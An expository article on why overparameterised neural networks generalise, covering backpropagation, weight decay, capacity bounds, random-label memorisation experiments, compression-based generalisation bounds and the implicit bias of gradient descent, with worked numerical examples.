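# Surprising behaviour of neural network training, and how far training is understood

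## Backpropagation, regularisation and what theory expected of them

Programmers train neural networks with gradient descent, using derivatives computed by backpropagation. Every step is exact, public and easy to write down, but predicting what the procedure will produce from a particular network and set of examples is much harder. Since 2016, the results have repeatedly surprised researchers.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. They add that the trained network consists of millions of numbers, and that nobody has found a comparably short account of what those numbers do.

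### The training rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant offset, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) leave out the offsets and write the network as nested layers: f(x) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(… σ_1(W_1 x) …)), where each W is one layer's table of weights and each σ is that layer's fixed function. The programmer chooses the layers and the fixed functions, and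 training changes only the weights.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. It is a penalty for the distance between each output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. The gradient, g, lists for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed fixed.

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes this list. It runs the network forward, stores every unit's output, and then works back from the output to the first layer, applying the chain rule of calculus at each unit and reusing the results from later layers. The pseudocode in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has one routine for each direction; the backward one takes the stored values and returns a derivative for every weight and offset. This part of training is well understood, and the derivatives are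 exact up to rounding, except that a ReLU has no derivative at precisely zero, where programs use a conventional value.

Gradient descent uses the gradient g to move the weights w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces w with w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the examples, which is noisier than using all of them but takes a fraction of the computation. Backpropagation is the method for computing the gradient, although people often use the name for the whole procedure. The surprises all concern the descent.

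The aim is a network that works on examples it has not seen. Researchers therefore keep some data back and compare the training error, on the examples used for training, with the test error, on the rest. A model overfits when it captures accidents of the training examples and does worse on new ones as a result. Regularisation is anything added to training to favour solutions that should do better on new data, and the commonest explicit kind is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

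w becomes (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The number λ sets the strength of the weight decay. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, because the derivative of that penalty with respect to each weight w is λw.

One training step can be worked out by hand for a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. With no offsets or nonlinear functions, the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. The only training example is x = 2 with target 3, the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. In the forward pass, the hidden unit produces 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the output is 1 × 1 = 1, so the error is 1 − 3 = −2 and the loss is 2. In the backward pass, the derivative for w₂ is the error times the hidden unit's value, −2 × 1 = −2. The derivative for w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. With η = 0.1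 and λ = 0.1, the shrinking factor is 1 − ηλ = 0.99. The update changes w₂ to 0.99 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.19 and w₁ to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.895. The output is now about 2.13, and the loss has dropped from 2 to about 0.38.

Even this network has more than one right answer. Any two weights whose product is 1.5 fit the example exactly, whether they are 1.5 and 1 or 0.015 and 100. Without weight decay, the pair that gradient descent reaches depends on where it started. With weight decay, repeated steps from this starting point lead to two equal weights of about 1.21, at the price of an output of 2.95 where the target is 3. All the exact pairs compute the same function here, so the choice between them makes no difference to new inputs. In larger networks it can make all the difference. (Weight decay has other effects too, among them effects on the course of training itself.)

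Two other regularisers are common. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit.

### The U-shaped curve

Around 2015, a student of machine learning would have learned to expect a U-shaped curve when plotting test error against model size. The error should first fall, because a bigger model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rise, because a still bigger one has room to fit the noise. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives the standard illustration of fitting a line to scattered dots. A straight line misses some of them, while a wiggly line can pass through every dot and still be useless for predicting the next one.

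The usual justification is the bias-variance account. Suppose someone trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth; variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

and the noise is beyond anyone's control. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this to networks and concluded that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units." Their own experiments fitted the conclusion badly. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) goes back over them and finds that variance fell as the networks grew, on both of the datasets it re-examines. Geman and colleagues had put this down to "convergence issues" and kept the claim.

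Another body of theory concerned how well a class of models could fit arbitrary data. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible labelling. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can split three points in every possible way if the points are not in a row, but cannot do this for any set of four. Rademacher complexity is a related measure. It is calculated by labelling the training inputs with coin flips, finding the model in the class that agrees best with the flips, and averaging that agreement over many rounds. If a class can match any sequence of flips, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the model has found a real pattern.

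These measures can be used to bound the gap between training and test error. With n examples and VC dimension d, the gap is at most about √(d/n) for every function in the class at once. For ReLU networks, Bartlett and colleagues report that d grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4.5 even ignoring the layers. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Baum and Haussler had reached a similar result for networks of simple threshold units in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* in 1988. To get the error down to a fraction ε, their bound requires about 1/ε examples per weight, up to a logarithmic factor, or ten per weight for a 10 per cent error.

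A network can still generalise when the theory gives no guarantee that it will. The matching lower bounds show only that every learning method fails on some distribution of data, which need not be the distribution of photographs. Expecting overfitting required a further assumption, that a model which fits noisy data too well will not generalise. Bartlett and colleagues trace this rule of thumb to most of the classical textbooks. The number of weights was also an unreliable measure of capacity. Their survey describes a two-layer network, built with a slightly wavy version of the ReLU, that has only one adjustable weight but infinite VC dimension.

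### Doubts before 2015

Some people who trained networks had noticed that the expected rise in error often did not happen. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote a commentary after refereeing papers for NIPS, the main neural network conference, and listed four questions that he thought largely unanswered. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reprints them. The question that lasted was the first, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Breiman also asked what the effective number of parameters is, when one should stop training, and why backpropagation (in the loose sense) does not head for a poor local minimum, meaning a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist elsewhere.

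*High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) repeats the list's questions about overfitting and local minima and says they still have "striking relevance". *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) addresses the effective number of parameters. It reports that the number of weights alone is a poor guide to how many examples a network can fit, because the data and nearly every component of the training routine also affect that number.

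Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, offered a partial answer to the overfitting question. Consider a two-layer network whose units respond along a smooth, bounded curve, and suppose that the magnitudes of the weights at each unit add up to no more than A. Then the chance of misclassifying a new input is at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of about

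A³ √(log n / m)

where n is now the number of inputs to the network and m the number of training examples. The number of hidden units does not appear. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, the term is about 0.2 when A is 2 and about 1.7, which is useless, when A is 4. Extra units cost nothing as long as the total stays under A. So the size of the weights can matter more than their number, and this gave weight decay and early stopping, both of which tend to keep weights small, a theoretical justification that they had lacked.

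The result guarantees that a network will generalise only if training finds small weights that fit the data, and it doesn't establish whether training does find them. The guarantee also weakens fast with depth. Bartlett's earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization …*, gave the version for ℓ layers, in which A is raised to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2. With A equal to 2, that factor is 8 for two layers and more than 10¹⁶ for ten.

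Caruana, Lawrence and Giles gave the most direct evidence against the U in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000). They sampled a sine curve at 21 points, added noise, and fitted the resulting points with polynomials and with networks. A polynomial of order 20 fitted the points well but swung wildly between them. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, stayed close to the curve even when trained to completion. They then tried seven harder problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a vehicle, with networks of up to 800 hidden units and only 100 to 1,000 training examples. The oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and only slightly.

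Their explanation was that training starts from small weights, and large ones take many steps to build up, so the network learns simple functions before complicated ones. As the 800-unit network trained on the pronunciation task, it most closely resembled first the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit one, then the best 50-unit one. Early stopping would end training partway through this progression. Since early stopping is itself a regulariser, one could still believe the older view that big networks generalised because something constrained them.

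### Four things "understanding training" can mean

Disagreements about how well anyone understands training often come from running together four different achievements.

Computing the gradient is a solved problem. Backpropagation does it, for any network that people actually train.

Describing the path of the weights means predicting how they will move over thousands of steps without running the program. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress how favourable the conditions are: "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", and a researcher can record every weight and gradient. Complexity makes prediction difficult, since the movement of each weight depends on the others and on the data. Simon and colleagues think a theory is emerging, but they still call present understanding "primitive".

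Which solution training reaches is a separate question, because many solutions fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible input combinations, and showed them the right answer for 64. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the rest, about 2 × 10¹⁹, all with zero training error. A learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the unseen half. The trained networks did much better when the true function was simple, so something in the architecture or the training favours a tiny minority of the candidates. Understanding training in this sense means knowing which minority it is and why it is favoured. The final weights alone would not answer this, because, as Lillicrap and Kording point out, one can inspect every weight of an image classifier and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

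Predicting how the solution behaves on new inputs includes predicting test error on data like the training data and, harder, behaviour on inputs unlike anything in training. Researchers tried to use capacity bounds to predict test error without studying the training path or the solution, by covering every function that the network could represent. Caruana and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt this approach. When they replaced gradient descent with conjugate gradient, a faster optimiser, the same networks on the same data reached a lower training error and overfitted badly. The class of functions had not changed, so no measure of its capacity could explain the difference.

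## Networks that memorise random labels yet generalise on real ones (2016)

Capacity bounds depend on how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how well the image classifiers of the day could do this. They replaced every label in standard image datasets with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the networks as before. The labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising.

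### Training on random labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks were small versions of two image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had at least 24 weights per training photograph.

Networks trained on random labels fitted them almost perfectly, with no change to the learning rate or any other setting. Training took longer by only a small factor, though Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down badly.

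| Network | Weights (millions) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, no regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100% | 89.05% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 99.82% | 81.22% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100% | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 99.34% | 50.39% | 50.51% |

The regularisers were weight decay and random cropping of the pictures for the first two networks, and weight decay alone for the plain ones. After training on random labels, every network scored about 10 per cent on the test pictures, the same as guessing.

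The result held at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network that had not been tuned for the task reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the images or replaced them with random noise, and the networks still fitted every training example. In another series of experiments, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, a network could therefore memorise the wrong labels and still learn patterns from the rest that held on the test data.

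### Why capacity bounds lose their content

Networks that fit random labels perfectly have a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of 1, so the generalisation bound based on it allows any test error. Bounds based on VC dimension are no more informative.

Any bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as true ones. With random labels, the gap was 90 percentage points. Even with the tightest possible constants, such a bound must therefore allow a 90-point gap for the small Inception network on true labels, where the test error without regularisers was about 14 per cent.

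Gradient descent itself found the weights that fitted the random labels, so it is not limited to a small, simple part of the class, where a bound might have been informative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) similarly argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the reachable functions formed a simple class, training would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have shown this.

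Bartlett's 1998 bound, which depends on the size of the weights, does not cover ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues judged that later versions using other measures of weight size did not explain the results either. They also rejected uniform stability, a measure of how much a trained model can change when one training example changes, as an explanation. Uniform stability does not depend on how the labels relate to the pictures, so it is the same for true and random labels.

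A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. Each successive point along the line switches on one more unit, whose output weight can be set to correct the answer there without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough, and all the networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many.

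### Switching off the regularisers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation explained why these oversized networks generalised on real data by turning it off. For the small Inception network, removing weight decay but keeping the random crops raised test accuracy from 89.05 to 89.31 per cent. Removing both lowered it to 85.75 per cent.

On ImageNet the regularisers mattered much more. Test accuracy was 77.84 per cent with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures), 72.95 per cent with augmentation alone, and 59.80 per cent with none of them. A loss of 18 points is large in practice, but guessing would score only 0.1 per cent, so the network kept most of its ability to generalise without the regularisers.

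Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With both dropout and weight decay turned on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error."

The conclusion applies only to regularisers at the strengths people normally used. The small AlexNet, for example, failed to fit random labels with weight decay on, and a strong enough penalty would presumably stop any network from fitting them. The experiment also used gradient descent throughout, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that it acts as a regulariser itself, because in linear models it finds solutions with small weights.

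### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks that can memorise random labels treat real data the same way. They trained a network for a single pass through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. The network classified some real digits correctly almost every time and others almost never. When noise replaced the pictures, the error rates of the examples differed no more than chance would produce. Real digits should have shown the same uniformity if the network had been storing examples one at a time. The easy digits probably share patterns that the network learned within the first pass.

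Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned functions were. They searched a small box around each data point for another point that the network would classify differently. The more data points have such a neighbour, the more finely the network has divided the space of inputs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on noise had many more such data points than networks trained on real pictures. Adding examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data.

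They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards, much as Caruana and colleagues had seen in 2000. They also found that well-tuned dropout could make noise harder to fit without harming performance on real data, so explicit regularisers can do more than the 2016 figures suggest. They doubted that any measure of capacity that ignores the data could explain generalisation, because the same network behaves so differently on different data.

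### A bound that counts bits

The 2016 paper concluded that researchers had "yet to discover a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Zhang, Bengio and colleagues maintained this view in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They proposed ruling out any candidate measure that has the same value for natural and randomised data, because such a measure cannot explain generalisation.

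Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that a measure passing this test has existed for decades. It comes from the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, assign each function h that the network might compute a positive share P(h), with all the shares adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test risk ≤ training risk + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

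where n is the number of training examples, the logarithms are natural, and risk here means the rate of error.

The proof treats the training examples as a random sample. For a function h chosen before seeing them, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root above. Since the values of P(h) add up to at most 1, the chance that at least one function has a training error below its true error by more than its own ε is at most δ.

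The formula does not depend on the size of the class, so a function with a large share gets a tight guarantee even if the class also contains functions that fit any noise. The shares need not be correct, and training need not use them. A poor choice of shares loosens the bound, but the bound still holds.

A convenient choice is to give a function whose compressed description takes C bits a share of roughly 2^(−C). Then log 1/P(h) is about 0.69 × C, plus a small correction for marking where the file ends. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed a network for MNIST to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits, which makes log 1/P(h) about 2,120. For 95 per cent confidence, δ = 0.05, which adds 3. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so dividing 2,123 by twice that number and taking the square root gives 0.133. The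 true error is therefore at most 13.3 percentage points above the compressed network's training error. With a sharper version of the formula, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 11.6 per cent, including the training error.

Without compression, the bound is useless. Storing the small Inception network's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each would give a penalty of about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

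The same arithmetic distinguishes true labels from random ones. With 50,000 examples, the penalty stays below 1 only if the network's description is shorter than about 144,000 bits. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them from the pictures can hardly have a shorter description than the labels. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, their bound was 100 per cent however they compressed the network.

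These bounds belong to a wider family, PAC-Bayes bounds, which use a distribution over acceptable functions instead of a single function. If many settings of the weights would work equally well, the description needs fewer bits because it doesn't have to specify one exactly.

Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10, from Lotfi and colleagues, as evidence of how tight such guarantees can be. That bound depends on a prior built from data. Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on part of the training set, then counted only the bits needed to describe later changes to it. There were hardly any changes, so the bound amounted to testing the first network on the remaining images. They say that a result of this kind is "no explanation for generalization at all". With a prior fixed before any training, their bound for CIFAR-10 was much weaker, at 58.2 per cent, though still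 well below the 90 per cent error of guessing. For ImageNet the corresponding bound was 93.5 per cent.

Such bounds now exist for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative ones, which required extreme compression because each document counted as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example, which greatly increases the number of examples and gives informative bounds for larger models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends the bounds to models whose size and training data grow together.

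### The same effect in a polynomial

Wilson also argues that fitting noise while generalising on real data is not unique to neural networks. One of his examples is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty on each squared coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses the constant and linear terms and leaves the rest at zero, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the fit uses the higher terms too and passes through every point. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it penalises some solutions more than others without ruling any out.

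The other example is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, chosen here so that similar pictures tend to get similar outputs. It matched every training label in CIFAR-10 even as more labels were altered, and its test accuracy declined gradually, as the networks' had. Zhang and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2016. They fitted the MNIST training set exactly with a kernel method, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples, and it misclassified only 1.2 per cent of the test digits. Adding regularisation did not help.

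These examples show that a perfect fit to noise is compatible with good generalisation, which removes much of the paradox. But Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, and the Gaussian process has a built-in preference for smooth functions. Nobody designed the 2016 networks to favour simple image classifiers, yet they generalised even with all explicit regularisers turned off.

### Why training finds compressible networks

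The countable-hypothesis bound applies to a network whatever process produced it. Given a short description of the network, the bound provides a guarantee about new data, but it doesn't explain why a short description exists. That must depend partly on the data, which have to allow a compressible fit, and partly on training, which has to find one among the many solutions that fit equally well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Simplicity also depends on the language of description, since an encoding that gives one function a short description can give another a long one. They conclude that appeals to Occam's razor leave a gap in the explanation. The bounds themselves hold whether or not the world is simple, and the assumption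 is needed only to predict, before training, that they will be tight enough to be useful.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a more practical problem. They found that most of the numerical value of Lotfi and colleagues' bounds came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the amount of data. The complexity term barely changed as examples were added, on both CIFAR-10 and the easier MNIST. An ordinary network fits its training data almost perfectly, so a bound that depends on the many errors of a heavily compressed substitute may reflect the compression more than the original network.

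Wilson suggests that training finds good solutions because, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise may vastly outnumber those that do not, so even a crude search would find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a setting fit the data, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. Larger networks also seem to tend more strongly towards compressible solutions, and Wilson calls the reason for this a "fascinating open question".

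*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of the idea. It considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from all the settings that fit the n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d would explain the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is because the large network can reproduce the small one with an enormous number of slightly different settings, which together fill far more of the space of weights than the settings that fit the examples but generalise badly.

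For example, with W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the product wdWD is 200,000, while the VC dimension of the large network is on the order of 100 million. The theorem also covers wrong labels, but its guarantee is much weaker there. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, the guarantee is about Wε, so at a width of 1,000 it is informative only when well under one label in a thousand is wrong, a far smaller fraction than the networks of 2016 tolerated.

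This explanation attributes the preference for simple functions to the architecture, so the optimiser needs no special property to produce it. A related measure supports the idea on real data. Zhang and Louis used a Gaussian process to approximate the probability that random weights would fit the training set, and computed a bound from it. The bound tracked both the difficulty of the dataset and the fall in error as examples were added. However, it doesn't take the optimiser into account, so it cannot explain why Caruana and colleagues had seen the same networks overfit badly under conjugate gradient.

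*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares trained networks with an ideal compressor, which minimises the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose that a rule based on colour takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct, while a rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total up to 20,000 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer beyond that. Marty and colleagues trained networks on altered MNIST digits in which colour, shape and a small watermark all helped to predict the label. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched between these features in the same order as the compressor. The theory predicts which solution a network will learn, but only by assuming that learners compress.

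A derivation would have to start from gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) attempts one for very wide networks trained with added noise. It finds that their effective width collapses, so the learned function has far fewer linear pieces than the network could produce. This limit on the number of pieces is often still too weak to give an informative bound on test error, because the functions that satisfy it form a very large class.

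## The implicit bias of gradient descent (2017)

Many settings of the weights can fit the training data exactly, and all of them have the same loss. Gradient descent still ends at a particular one, and in simple models mathematicians can work out which. Its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. From 2017, implicit bias became the leading candidate explanation for why networks that could memorise random labels generalised when trained on real ones, even without regularisers.

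### One equation with many solutions

Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. It fits the example exactly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The solutions of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 form a line through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). If the error is e = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 and the loss is e²/2, the derivative of the loss is e for w₁ and 2e for w₂, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), gradient descent can reach only points of the form (t, 2t), so it ends at the solution (1, 2). From (3, 0), it can reach only points of the form (3 + t, 2t), so it ends at (3.4, 0.8).

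The point (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution. Its squared weights add up to 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8). The line of solutions is perpendicular to (1, 2), so a path in that direction is the shortest way from the starting point to the line. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution nearest to where it starts, which is the minimum-norm solution when it starts at zero.

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same reasoning works for any number of weights. For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum throughout training. Any other exact solution differs from the final one by a vector at right angles to every training input, and by Pythagoras's theorem, adding such a vector can only make the weight vector longer.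 The argument does not depend on the order of the examples, so it also covers stochastic gradient descent. It requires a linear model, squared loss, weights that start at zero and training that reaches zero error.

A little weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. Without it, weights that start at (3, 0) end up differing from (1, 2) by (2.4, −1.2), a difference that has no effect on the error. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay strength of 0.01, this difference is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, and training from any starting point leads to about (0.998, 1.996). The error roughly halves at every step at first, while the difference takes about 690 steps to halve. Simon and colleagues describe the limiting case of infinitesimal weight decay and unlimited training time, in which training first minimises the loss and then minimises the norm among the weights that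 achieve that loss.

### Classifiers whose weights keep growing

Classification usually uses a different loss, the logistic loss. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a linear model gives each input x the score w·x. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the score. It falls as m rises but never reaches zero. If some weights classify every example correctly, scaling them up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best and training makes the weights grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights.

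Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance from the closest training example is as large as possible. (They considered boundaries through the origin.) The support vector machine, an older method of classification, finds this boundary by design. Gradient descent finds it although the loss contains no term for the margin. After t steps the weights are

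w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example an m of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The exponential tail of the loss produces this result. If one example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, their contributions to the gradient are roughly e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the first is about 22,000 times as large. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary supply almost all of the gradient, and the final direction is a combination of those examples alone. With a loss whose tail decays more slowly, such as a power of m, the direction need not be the maximum-margin one.

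The theorem requires a linear model, data that a linear boundary can separate, a loss with an exponential tail and a sufficiently small step size. Unlike the regression result, it holds for any starting point, because the weights keep growing until their initial values are negligible by comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, explains that maximum margin identifies one solution among the many that separate the data, as minimum norm does in regression.

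Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total.

This slow drift may account for an odd pattern in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data without regularisation:

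| Passes | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss on held-out pictures more than doubled while the error rate on them fell. In the linear theory, both trends follow from growing weights. The loss on any misclassified held-out example rises with log t, even as the boundary improves. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have been too early. But the theorem does not cover the network in this experiment, and the gain after the training error reached zero was tiny.

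### From linear models to deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Raw scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a network separates the classes, so Lyu and Li divided the smallest m in the training set by the L-th power of the weight vector's length and called this the normalised margin.

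Their theorem applies once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof for ordinary steps requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

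The conclusion is also weaker than in the linear case. Every direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. But a direction can satisfy these conditions without maximising the margin, just as the ground can be level at a mountain pass as well as at a summit. The weights may therefore approach a direction whose margin is well below the largest possible.

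The theorem is also limited to the weights, and two networks with weights of equal length can compute very different functions. Soudry and colleagues point out that researchers know how to translate a bias in the weights into a bias in the function only in special cases, such as deep linear networks. Many current architectures fall outside the theorem because they have offsets or connections that skip layers. However, *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Cai and colleagues of convergence to a margin-maximisation problem for some networks without the scaling property.

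### Filling in a matrix

Regression with deep networks was harder than classification, so theorists looked for the simplest problem in which layers matter. They chose matrix completion, which means recovering the missing entries of a table of numbers from the known ones. Without assumptions about the table, the missing entries could be anything. The problem becomes solvable if the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows.

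Gunasekar and colleagues wrote the unknown matrix as a product of two others and trained the factors by gradient descent, which amounts to training a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. The factors were large enough to produce a matrix of any rank. In one experiment they measured a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 through 300 random weighted sums of its entries, far too few to determine a general matrix. Gradient descent on the factors, with small steps and a start near zero, recovered the matrix well. Gradient descent on the entries fitted the measurements equally well but recovered the matrix badly. The two procedures could represent the same matrices and used the same loss function, so they differed only in how the weights described the matrix.

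Gunasekar and colleagues proposed an explanation based on singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to each other, and the singular values are the sizes of these pieces. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. They conjectured that with tiny steps and starting values close to zero, training reaches the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for the case where the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Most sets of measurements do not have this property.

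Experiments with more layers cast doubt on the conjecture. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) filled in the missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices using products of two, three and four factors. All three versions matched the minimum nuclear norm solution when many entries were known, but none did when few were known. In that case, their solutions had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a version of rank that varies smoothly, and the deeper factorisations recovered the matrix more accurately.

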